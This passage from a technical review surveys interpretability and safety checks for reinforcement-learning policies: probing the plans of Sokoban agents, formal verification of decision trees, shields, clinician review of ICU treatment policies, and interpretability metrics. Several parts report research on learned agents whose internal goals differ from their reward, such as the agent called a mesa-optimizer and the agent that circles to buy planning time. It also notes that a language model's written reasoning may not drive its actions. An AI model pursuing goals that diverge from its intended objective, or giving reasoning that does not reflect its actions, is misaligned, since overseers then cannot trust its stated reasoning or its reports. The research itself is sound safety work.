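DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, six such *thinking steps* raised the success rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues found that the plan improves during this time. They made their agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks.

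They also varied the length of the corridor in levels like those described above. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for a corridor of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. One would expect this if the plan grows backwards from the far end of the corridor and the agent avoids the mistake only once the plan reaches the entrance. This result is good evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe.

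The agent in the 2024 study had no action for standing still, but it often walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it did this to gain time to plan, even though every step reduced its reward. When the agent started to circle, the F1 score of its plan averaged 51.1, compared with 68.1 at the same point in other games. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other games. Forcing the agent to think for six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles. A few circles may still be accidental, but the explanation fits well, and it would have been hard to find by watching the agent play.

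### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network without using probes. They found 20 in which a high value at a square means a box will move from there in a particular direction. Ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. They couldn't work out what another 21 do.

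They then examined the weights that connect the channels. Suppose a box is at square 3 of a row and the target is at square 7. In an idealised version of the process, the network first marks "right" at square 3 and at square 6, from which a push would put the box on the target. Some weights extend the route forwards from the box and others backwards from the target, until the two parts meet at squares 4 and 5. If the route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

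Experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two competing routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Repeatedly clearing what the path channels had carried over from earlier reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, but clearing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

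Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent channels and the agent probe, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The paper concludes that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That seems too strong for the box probe, which did nearly as well as the box channels. The probe figures are also identical to those for the hard levels in the 2024 study, so the channel and probe results may not be comparable.

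The plan also shows that the agent's preferences differ slightly from its reward. Each step reduces the reward, so the agent should prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but the path channels do not represent route length. The agent takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is normally the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

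One paper describes the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Most of the same team had been more cautious in 2024, when they found no sign that the network compared the values of several complete plans. The later paper shows partial routes competing, but whether that counts as pursuing a goal depends largely on the definition.

### A maze agent

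*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes how editing a more ordinary network also changed an agent's route. The agent looks for cheese in a maze. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained by Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ran past the coin. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner, so heading for the corner usually brought the agent close to the cheese.

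The maze agent's network takes a 64 × 64 pixel image of a maze that can be up to 25 × 25 squares, so its input doesn't line up neatly with the squares. Editing activations therefore doesn't require the exact match between memory and board that a DRC has. But the maze agent is still a small convolutional network, and convolutional layers roughly preserve the layout of an image.

### Were these networks partly interpretable by design?

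The layout of a DRC made the researchers' work much easier because they knew where to look for information about a square, and a probe needed only 32 numbers at a time. However, the architecture doesn't determine what those numbers mean. A concept bottleneck determines both where information is and what it means, because people choose the quantities in advance. It seems fair to call the DRC partly interpretable by design, even if nobody chose the design for that reason.

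The recurrent layers seem to matter less. Bush and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent network, a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for the boxes' routes worked best around the tenth block, and those for the agent's path around the sixteenth. Editing the network's activations also changed the agent's route. But every block of this ResNet kept the 8 × 8 layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether researchers could have found the plan without that layout. Bush and colleagues expect their probes would need changing for agents that use fully connected layers to control simulated robots, because such layers have no spatial layout. Training a fully connected network on Sokoban and looking for its plan could test how much the layout matters.

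The network's small size also helped Taufeeque and colleagues interpret it. It has 1.29 million parameters, and a few people can look through its 96 channels by hand. The researchers also knew the rules of Sokoban, so they could guess what a plan would contain. Even so, more than a fifth of the channels remain unexplained, whereas every comparison in a decision tree with readable inputs has a known meaning.

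### Building a network to answer questions

*Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) argues against relying on this kind of analysis. Standard networks learn a lot about their surroundings but are built only to output actions, so extracting what else they have learned takes a lot of time and effort. The paper's alternative, QDIN, takes a question as input along with the state. It has one module for choosing actions and others for different types of question, such as which squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps, how far away a goal is, and which of two goals is better.

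Zakershahrak tested it in grid worlds of up to 32 × 32 squares, training on the reward, on the questions, or on both. In the table, overlap is the number of squares in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Training | Reachable squares (overlap) | Error in distance | Correct comparisons | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 0.89 |
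| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.82 |

With both kinds of training, the network answered questions nearly as well as the specialist and lost 0.07 of the return. Without the separate modules, the overlap fell by 0.18 and the return by 0.04. On combined questions not seen in training, the network was right 73% of the time, compared with 41% for a network without specialised modules.

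Zakershahrak takes the good answers and poor return in the second row as evidence that acting and answering need different representations. This result is less surprising than the paper suggests, since that network never trained on the reward. It also points to a problem with using such answers to understand an agent, because the correct answers in training came from the rules of the environment, not from what the agent then did. A warehouse robot might correctly answer that it can reach the loading dock while its action module sends it somewhere else for unrelated reasons.

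The Sokoban probes predict where the agent is about to go. A purpose-built module could do the same if it were trained on the agent's own later moves, but researchers would still have to edit the network to check that the prediction and the action had the same cause. Designers also have to decide in advance what the modules should detect, and few would have thought to include one that detects whether the agent is walking in circles to gain time.

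### Agents built on language models

The most capable agents of 2026 are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning. An early example, DeepSeek-R1, learned to correct itself in its written reasoning, and Bush and colleagues cite this as a reason to study how planning emerges. But methods that work on a Sokoban network may not work on a model with thousands of times as many parameters.

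Taufeeque and colleagues compare their work with research on language models such as GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models are more complex than the Sokoban network, but the algorithms researchers have explained in them are mostly simpler. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku contains many such explanations, but each holds only for a particular prompt. The explanation of the Sokoban network is based on its weights, which are the same for every level.

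A language model also has no board to match its hidden state against. The plan of an agent repairing a program might concern files, tests and functions that don't exist yet. Nobody can list all the possibilities in advance, whereas Bush and colleagues had only five possible answers per square. Interpretable designs have the same problem. A decision tree needs named inputs and a manageable set of actions, but this agent reads and writes text. Query modules like Zakershahrak's need correct answers for training. These are easy to compute in a grid world, but not for a question such as whether the agent can finish the repair by the end of the day.

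A more modest design, similar to NEXUS, would use readable rules to choose between named subtasks, such as running the tests or editing a file, and the language model to carry out each one. A reader could see why the agent started editing a file, but not why it made a particular change.

Some language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they act. That text might not determine the action, even though it makes these agents look easier to understand than a Sokoban network. Similarly, a probe can find a prediction that the agent doesn't use. To test whether the text affects the action, an experimenter could replace a step in the written plan and see whether the agent follows the new step.

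## What must a policy provide to be a safeguard in deployment?

Before putting a policy in charge of a machine, an engineer needs to know whether it will ever do something unacceptable. *Formal verification* can settle this by proving that the policy has a stated property in every state of a given set. Test runs are not enough, because they cover only some of the states the machine might get into.

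Decision trees suit such proofs because each comparison in the tree is a linear inequality, such as "ball position ≤ 19", and the inequalities along the path to a leaf define exactly the states in which the tree takes that leaf's action. A solver can search those states for one that breaks the property, and it either finds one or proves that none exists.

The easiest property to check is *robustness*, meaning that small changes to the state don't change the action. Suppose a tree moves the paddle right when the ball's position is above 19. Otherwise, the paddle stays put if its own position is at most 17 and moves left if it is higher. With the ball at 20 and the paddle at 14, the paddle moves right. The action would change to "stay" only if the ball's position fell by at least 1, and to "left" only if the paddle's position also rose by more than 3. An error of less than one unit in each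 number therefore can't change the move.

Bastani and colleagues ran this check at five random states on the 769-node tree that VIPER had distilled for Atari Pong. Each state took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distance to the nearest different action ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also used Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks, on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth, although they asked it for a much less precise answer. (This was a separately trained network, because the tree's teacher took images as input.)

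A robust policy can still perform badly. In Atari Pong, a policy that always moves the paddle left is perfectly robust but will soon lose. Bastani and colleagues studied robustness mainly because they could check it without a model of how the game's state changes, which they didn't have for Pong.

### Proving that a tree never loses

The rules of the toy version of Pong were known. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each leaf, so the game and the tree together form a list of linear rules, each applying in one region of states.

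The proof uses a separate set of variables for the state at each step. Let $D$ mean that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and is falling, $\phi_t$ that step $t$ follows the rules, and $R_t$ that the ball is rising at step $t$. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and up again. The claim is

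$$D \wedge \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40} \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \vee \dots \vee R_{40}.$$

A falling ball can only start to rise by hitting the paddle. It then bounces off the top and falls from the upper half again, so the same argument applies to every later round, and the proof covers games of any length.

The solver looks for a game in which the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false, and it found one for the 31-node tree. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether it made others.

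They repaired the fault in two ways. First, they used the counterexample to find a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and added a comparison at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. Second, they lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine, but this changes the game rather than the policy, and an engineer can't always change the hardware. After either repair, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

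### Full reward without stability

The cart-pole proofs were more limited. One tree had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and only for a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that another tree was *stable*, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the balance point if they start near it. The tree and its network both earned the full reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so a policy could earn full reward even if the pole never stopped wobbling.

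Changing the teacher produced a stable tree. The new teacher was a standard control-engineering method that calculates its actions from a model of the physics. The tree had a single comparison, with a linear formula in each leaf.

To prove stability, they used a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In 3.9 seconds, a solver found one showing that the pole settles from any state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of balance. The only alternative they knew of for networks was an exhaustive search, which had covered a tiny fraction of that region after more than ten minutes. This proof also relies on an approximation of the physics, though a closer one.

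### What a proof depends on

A proof covers only the policy that the solver checked, so the deployed policy must be the same one. Any later change to the tree, such as pruning or further training, requires a new proof.

Someone also has to state the property precisely. "The pole stays up" and "the pole settles" sound alike, but a policy can satisfy one and violate the other. Considerate driving would be much harder to define.

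Proving what outcomes a policy will produce requires a model of the environment as well as the policy. Without the environment model, a solver can compute which action a decision tree will take, but not what will happen next. If the model leaves out friction, the proof may not hold for a real machine, which has friction.

The policy doesn't have to be readable, though. Basic DAgger produced an unreadable 7,967-node tree for Pong, and a computer still measured its robustness in 36 to 40 seconds per state. Some researchers measure interpretability by verification time, which seems doubtful for a tree like this. Readability did help with the repair, because Bastani and colleagues had to find the faulty region by hand.

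### Training on the counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues left open whether a program could make such repairs automatically. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automatically repairs trees trained with SYMPOL. Its verifier starts from all possible initial states and works out, step by step, which states the policy can reach, rather than giving the whole game to a solver at once.

Suppose a robot starts somewhere between 0 and 1 on a line, and must never go beyond 1. Its tree moves it right by 0.5 if its position is at most 0.6, and left by 0.3 otherwise. The verifier cuts the starting range at 0.6. The first piece moves to between 0.5 and 1.1, and the second to between 0.3 and 0.7. The first piece now extends past 1, so the tree fails. The violation traces back to starting positions between 0.5 and 0.6.

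VESPA then trains the tree further, starting half of the practice episodes in regions like this one and the rest in the ordinary starting states. Without the counterexamples, training might rarely or never visit those regions. After training, the verifier checks the new tree, and the cycle repeats.

In tasks with several dimensions, the verifier encloses each set of reachable states in a simpler shape, which may include states that the agent can't reach. Because of these extra states, the verifier may report a violation that can't happen, but a verdict of "safe" is still a proof.

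König and colleagues tested VESPA on two tasks. In a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the car had to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. VESPA turned an unsafe tree into a provably safe one in 53 of 60 runs. Earlier proofs for this task had covered only 15–30% of the starting positions. (The 60 runs are not independent, because they include a pruned and an unpruned version of each tree.)

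It did less well on CartPole, where the aim was again 200 safe steps. The average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The counterexamples helped, since two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. But the verifier couldn't prove any of the trees with a nearly perfect return safe for all 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. König and colleagues conclude that return is a poor proxy for safety. This is probably right, although some of these trees may be safer than the verifier could prove.

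### Short formulas with endless cycles

A policy short enough to write on one line can still fail in ways that nobody notices. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for hidden failures in controllers for balancing a pendulum upright and for swinging up a pole on a cart.

They first trained a deep network for each task. They then used symbolic regression to fit formulas to its actions, and trained a small network with 10 neurons (25 for the cart) to imitate it. Finally, they adjusted the numbers in the formulas and small networks to raise the average return. This step was essential because, without it, a pendulum formula averaged −1,061, compared with −149 for the deep network. They also tested Landajuela and colleagues' pendulum formula, which divides by the cosine of the angle.

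A simulator divides time into short steps and can calculate each step in different ways. The *explicit* method moves the pendulum using its old velocity, while the *semi-implicit* method updates the velocity first. Both are approximations, so a controller meant for a real pendulum should work with either. The pendulum controllers come from a semi-implicit simulator with steps of 0.05 seconds. The table shows their average returns over 100 episodes, where 0 would be perfect.

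| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| New formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Landajuela and colleagues' formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |

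Halving the step length apparently doubles the number of steps in an episode, so a return of −300 in the last two columns is about as good as −150 in the first two. The shorter steps alone therefore did little harm. But at a step of 0.05, the explicit method made the formulas' returns three to five times worse, while the deep network was unaffected.

An average doesn't show whether every episode went slightly worse or a few went terribly. Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the starting positions with the worst results. They call a run that never comes close to the upright position a *persistent solution*. Some of these repeat forever. Under Landajuela and colleagues' formula, for example, the pendulum can keep turning in full circles, and every step lowers the return by at least 0.198 points, so the return falls without limit.

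Rounding errors can make a simulation show a cycle that doesn't exist, so they proved that the cycles exist. They described each cycle with a set of equations in which every state leads to the next and the last leads back to the first, one full turn later. They then used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain its true value, to show that an exact solution lies very close to the simulated one. The cycles are also stable, meaning a pendulum that starts near one stays near it.

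They did not prove that Landajuela and colleagues' formula has a cycle in the simulator used for training, where the pendulum settled upright in all 100 simulated runs. Cycles do appear with the semi-implicit method at steps of 0.01 or less, which should be closer to real physics. At a step of 0.001, one circle takes 1.84 seconds with the explicit method and 1.87 with the semi-implicit one. This close agreement suggests that the cycle is not an artifact of either simulator and that an ideal pendulum with a fast controller would behave the same way. The formula tuned by gradient has a cycle even in its own training simulator.

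In the pendulum task, the search found no stable cycles for the deep network, but it did find runs with returns well below average. The results for the pole on a cart were more mixed. The next table shows the worst 2,000-step runs the search found, with points deducted for fast movement. These controllers come from an explicit simulator with steps of 0.01.

| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005 | Semi-implicit, 0.005 |
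|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |
| Small network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more of these bad solutions, and they suggest that robustness grows with the number of parameters. Most of their results fit the first claim, but the second seems too strong for a study of two tasks and three kinds of controller. In particular, the small network did far worse than the formula in two of the four settings above, and the deep network failed badly when the time step changed.

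Their study doesn't show that engineers should simply deploy the deep network. Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove there is none, and the network was harder to check. In the cart task, they couldn't rigorously calculate its returns because the intervals grew too wide passing through its layers of 400 and 300 neurons. The study also didn't include decision trees, so it doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

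### Review by doctors

A solver can only check properties that someone has thought to state. In medicine, the list of things a treatment policy should never do is long and partly unwritten, so it makes sense to have doctors read the policy and point out problems.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy designed for such a review. For intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the policy recommends fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both or neither.

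Using records of 15,653 stays, they searched for *decision regions*, groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. The policy makes recommendations only in these regions and otherwise follows usual practice. The search reduced 102,844 moments in the records to 19 regions, so the whole policy fits in a 19-row table. They learned three versions of the policy, with rewards based on blood pressure, the estimated risk of death, and survival.

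Zhang and colleagues estimated from the records that all three versions would do better than current practice. These estimates give more weight to past patients whose treatment matched the policy. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a promising estimate doesn't guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe, and they use it only as a reason to inspect the policy closely.

Some of the recommendations made sense. In region 2, for example, blood pressure is only slightly low and most other measurements are normal. Doctors tended to give vasopressors, while two of the three versions recommended waiting.

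Others looked doubtful. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may hesitate to give more fluid in case it enters the lungs. The policy still tended to recommend fluids and vasopressors together. In regions 17 and 18, which contain the patients with the lowest blood pressure, two versions of the policy recommended no treatment. They may have learned that these patients were likely to die whatever doctors did, so that treatment brought little reward. A hospital would want to know this before using the policy, and the favourable estimates did not show it.

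This kind of review has limits. Doctors see the average patient in each region, but a particular patient may be far from that average because the program assigns patients to regions using a complicated measure of similarity. It is also hard to tell who is right when the policy and the doctors disagree. Zhang and colleagues read the notes for 50 patients on whom they disagreed and found general plans, but no reasons for specific treatments.

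A policy can also be easy to read and plausible but useless. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* presents a tree that chooses between drug combinations using three comparisons, based on drug dose, age and blood pressure. On the patients used to build the tree, its estimated mortality was 27.9%, compared with 47.3% for the doctors' decisions. On patients held out from each fit, the tree's estimated mortality rose to 37.9%. A doctor could not tell from reading the tree that giving everyone the same combination would have done about as well, at 37.0%.

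Even the better estimates of a policy's effect are projections rather than trial results. *ABC'S of AI* summarises OVISS, a 2025 study of a learned policy for when to start the drug vasopressin. Using data from more than 14,000 patients, the study projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if doctors had followed the policy.

Doctors can also review each recommendation at the bedside. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen showing advice presented as coming from an AI system. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers had invented the advice, and it was unsafe for two of the patients.

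The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, but the 19 physicians whose eyes were tracked looked at these no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The unsafe doses were extreme, so physicians might miss more of the subtle errors that a real system would make.

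In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians handle less obvious errors. Their system improved on doctors' past decisions overall but was much weaker in complex cases. They showed 228 physicians its advice on six complex cases. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed the advice blindly. They corrected many of the system's mistakes but still often chose a worse treatment. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time.

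Human review and formal checks can support each other. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) began by defining four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system. Once doctors have defined a hazard, a program can check every recommendation for it, including those nobody has time to read.

### Blocking unsafe actions

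An engineer can also leave the policy opaque and check each action before the agent carries it out. This is the job of a *shield*, an idea that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). A shield gives each state $s$ a set of permitted actions $\nabla(s)$. In the definition from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it only intervenes when the policy $\pi$ picks something outside that set:

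$$\pi_{\nabla}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \\ \text{an action from } \nabla(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the toy Pong example from the beginning, the paddle needs two moves to the right to catch the ball. With five steps left, a shield would permit all three actions, because the paddle can still reach the ball in time after a wrong move. With two steps left, it would permit only "right". The shield would permit the same actions whether a tree or a network was choosing them.

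As *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) notes, a shield is separate from the learning algorithm, so engineers can use it with any algorithm. But they still need a precise property and a model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program uses a model to calculate the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit. In a slippery grid world with lava, agents with shields set to limits of 1% and 0.1% had only a few accidents during training and soon earned high rewards. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training.

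A shield's safety guarantee depends on how accurate its model is. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that a shield makes decisions safe within the assumed model, which might not include, say, a wet floor. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* instead builds the model from the agent's experience and updates the shield with new data. This creates a trade-off between safety and learning, because the agent can't learn whether an action is safe if the shield always blocks it.

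Shields are also better at preventing accidents than at making an agent complete its task. No single push on Cyranka and colleagues' circling pendulum is dangerous, so a shield that only blocks dangerous actions would let the pendulum circle forever. The shield's designers would have to add a deadline for reaching the upright position.

People may also want to read the shield itself, especially if it often overrides the agent. Rieder and colleagues' decision trees make that possible.

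### Verifying the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network directly, which would make a distilled tree unnecessary. They have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

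Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property might be that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for each layer's output over a whole region of inputs. If the limits on the final output rule out a violation, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again. It can handle architectures much more complex than a small controller, including transformers. The times Bastani and colleagues measured with Reluplex in 2018 are therefore a poor guide to how long such a check would take now.

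Even so, Ladner and colleagues describe network verification as an open problem. One difficulty is that the running network may differ slightly from the verified one, because computers round numbers and different software can produce different outputs from the same weights. A counterexample close to the boundary may therefore be valid in one program and not in another. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for accepting counterexamples, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

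Controllers are harder to verify than classifiers because each action affects the next input. The competition's original format could not express a property that involves several uses of the same network, and the organisers introduced a more expressive format in 2026.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) explains why long runs are hard to verify. To check $T$ steps at once, a solver needs $T$ copies of the network, which can make the problem intractable. Checking a few steps at a time is easier, but errors in the estimated sets of reachable states build up. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) works forwards from the starting states to see where the system settles, and backwards from unsafe states to see what could lead to them.

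The 2023 paper also combines the two approaches by converting a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. Anything proved about this tree also holds for the network, whereas a proof about a distilled tree might not hold for the network it came from.

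## How is interpretability measured, and what does it cost in performance?

Converting a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree doesn't guarantee that the result is interpretable, because the tree can still be too large for anyone to read. Researchers need a measure of interpretability to compare designs and to find out how much making an agent readable reduces its return. Most papers on trees use the number of nodes as this measure.

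### Why node counts mislead

A node count ignores the shape of a decision tree, which affects how much work it takes to follow a decision. Two trees can each have 31 nodes, made up of 15 comparisons and 16 leaves. If one is balanced, every decision takes four comparisons. If the other is a rule list, where one branch of every comparison leads straight to an action, a decision takes between one and 15 comparisons. The average is 8.4 if the agent reaches all the leaves equally often, about twice as many as in the balanced tree.

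Counts are even less useful for comparing different kinds of policy. LunarLander has eight inputs and four actions, so a linear policy for it has 36 numbers. To pick an action, a person must do 32 multiplications and 32 additions, then find the largest of four results. A balanced tree of 35 nodes requires only four or five comparisons.

Kohler and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including those on VIPER, the bounding method and SYMPOL, for using node counts in this way. They also object to comparisons of running speed. Luo and colleagues, who developed INSIGHT, timed networks against logical rules, but such a test partly measures the software, because a network can use fast array operations or a graphics processor while the rules may run one at a time.

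### Policies rewritten as plain code

To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues rewrite each one as a plain Python program that carries out its operations one after another. They call this *unfolding*. It makes every operation visible, as in the MountainCar formulas shown earlier. Without it, a policy may be a single library call, which looks the same whether it runs four comparisons or thousands of multiplications.

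They then measure the time the program needs for one decision, as a proxy for the effort of following that decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. In a network or a linear policy, the two increase together because every decision uses every weight. A large tree can still run quickly because each decision follows only one path.

Kohler and colleagues distilled teacher networks from a public collection into 15 variants of linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games with object lists.

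Trees did better than small networks on time per decision but not always on size, which is consistent with Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks. Unfolding was essential because without it, policies of the same kind got nearly the same score regardless of how many parameters they had, which contradicts evidence that people's judgements of a tree depend on its size.

Kohler and colleagues also found that formal verification took less time for distilled networks that scored as more interpretable on their measures. This is expected, because a smaller network is quicker to run, shorter to print and easier for a solver to search. Verification time is not a good way to compare trees with networks, however, because the two need different solvers.

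### What the two measures leave out

Processor time is an imperfect measure of human effort. A processor multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, but a person can compare 0.02 with 0.05 at a glance and would need pen and paper to multiply 22.592 by 0.02. Processor time therefore probably understates how much easier trees are to follow than formulas.

Unfolding also removes some of the features that make programs readable. For example, a short loop that checks every missile on the screen becomes a separate block of code for each missile, so the program looks longer and harder than the version a person would read. First-order rules with variables would have the same problem.

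The most serious omission is the meaning of the inputs. *ReShap* uses a network to compress Atari screens into 16 features and distills the agent into a tree over those features. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the tree compares feature 13 with 0.81, then feature 7 with 1.97, then feature 11 with 20.08, and picks action 7. With only three comparisons, this path would score very well on time per decision. But the paper acknowledges that the features have no explicit meaning, so a language model given this path could only explain that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

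### Measuring how hard a policy is to question

In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed a more theoretical measure, based on how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. One such question is how many inputs would have to change for the decision to change.

For a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, a program can answer this by counting, for each leaf with a different action, the tests on the path to that leaf that the current state fails. The lowest count is the answer. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time every known method takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

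However, the ranking depends on the question. Another question is which smallest set of inputs guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. For a linear formula with a yes-or-no output, a program can find this set quickly by fixing the inputs that push hardest towards the decision until the rest can't overturn it. No fast method is known for decision trees.

These questions matter for both uses of interpretability. An investigator may want to know why an agent didn't brake, and an engineer may want to know how large a sensor error it would take to change the agent's action. But the measure rates classes of model by how the difficulty of answering such questions grows. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger produced for Pong belongs to the same class as a three-node tree, so the measure can't show whether a particular tree is readable.

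*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) also proposes metrics that are computed without human judges, from logical rules that describe an agent. An activation rate helps assess how well the agent's behaviour for each action generalises, and distances between sets of rules can show when it has learned a new skill. These metrics may be useful, but they describe the agent's behaviour more than how hard the agent is to understand.

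### Can people work out the next action?

Another way to measure interpretability is to test how well people can use a policy. Silva and colleagues gave 15 participants three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what it would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the rule list much higher than the network and finished faster with both.

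Silva and colleagues don't report how many of the predictions were right, so the participants may have answered quickly but incorrectly. On the other hand, the setup favored the network, because the researchers had reduced its weights to binary values and removed its activation functions to spare participants tedious arithmetic. When participants later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

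In *ReShap*, 50 participants saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man and had to infer what a distilled tree would do. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust, but they present the results in charts without exact figures. The questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the printed tree begins by testing feature 13 against 0.81, so a participant with that tree couldn't have taken the first step. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree, but as published, the study is weak evidence that people could follow the tree.

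The best-controlled of these studies is by Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* It tested whether a policy is easier to understand when a tree describes only how it differs from a familiar policy. Participants memorised the strategy of a player called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of a maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then predicted the moves of a second player. A *complete* tree had a move in every leaf, while a *contrastive* tree had the label "same as Alice" in the leaves where the two players agreed.

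Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The table shows how often the rest answered correctly.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86.3% | 80.4% |
| Large | Small | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Small | Large | 82.6% | 71.7% |
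| Large | Large | 90.0% | 80.0% |

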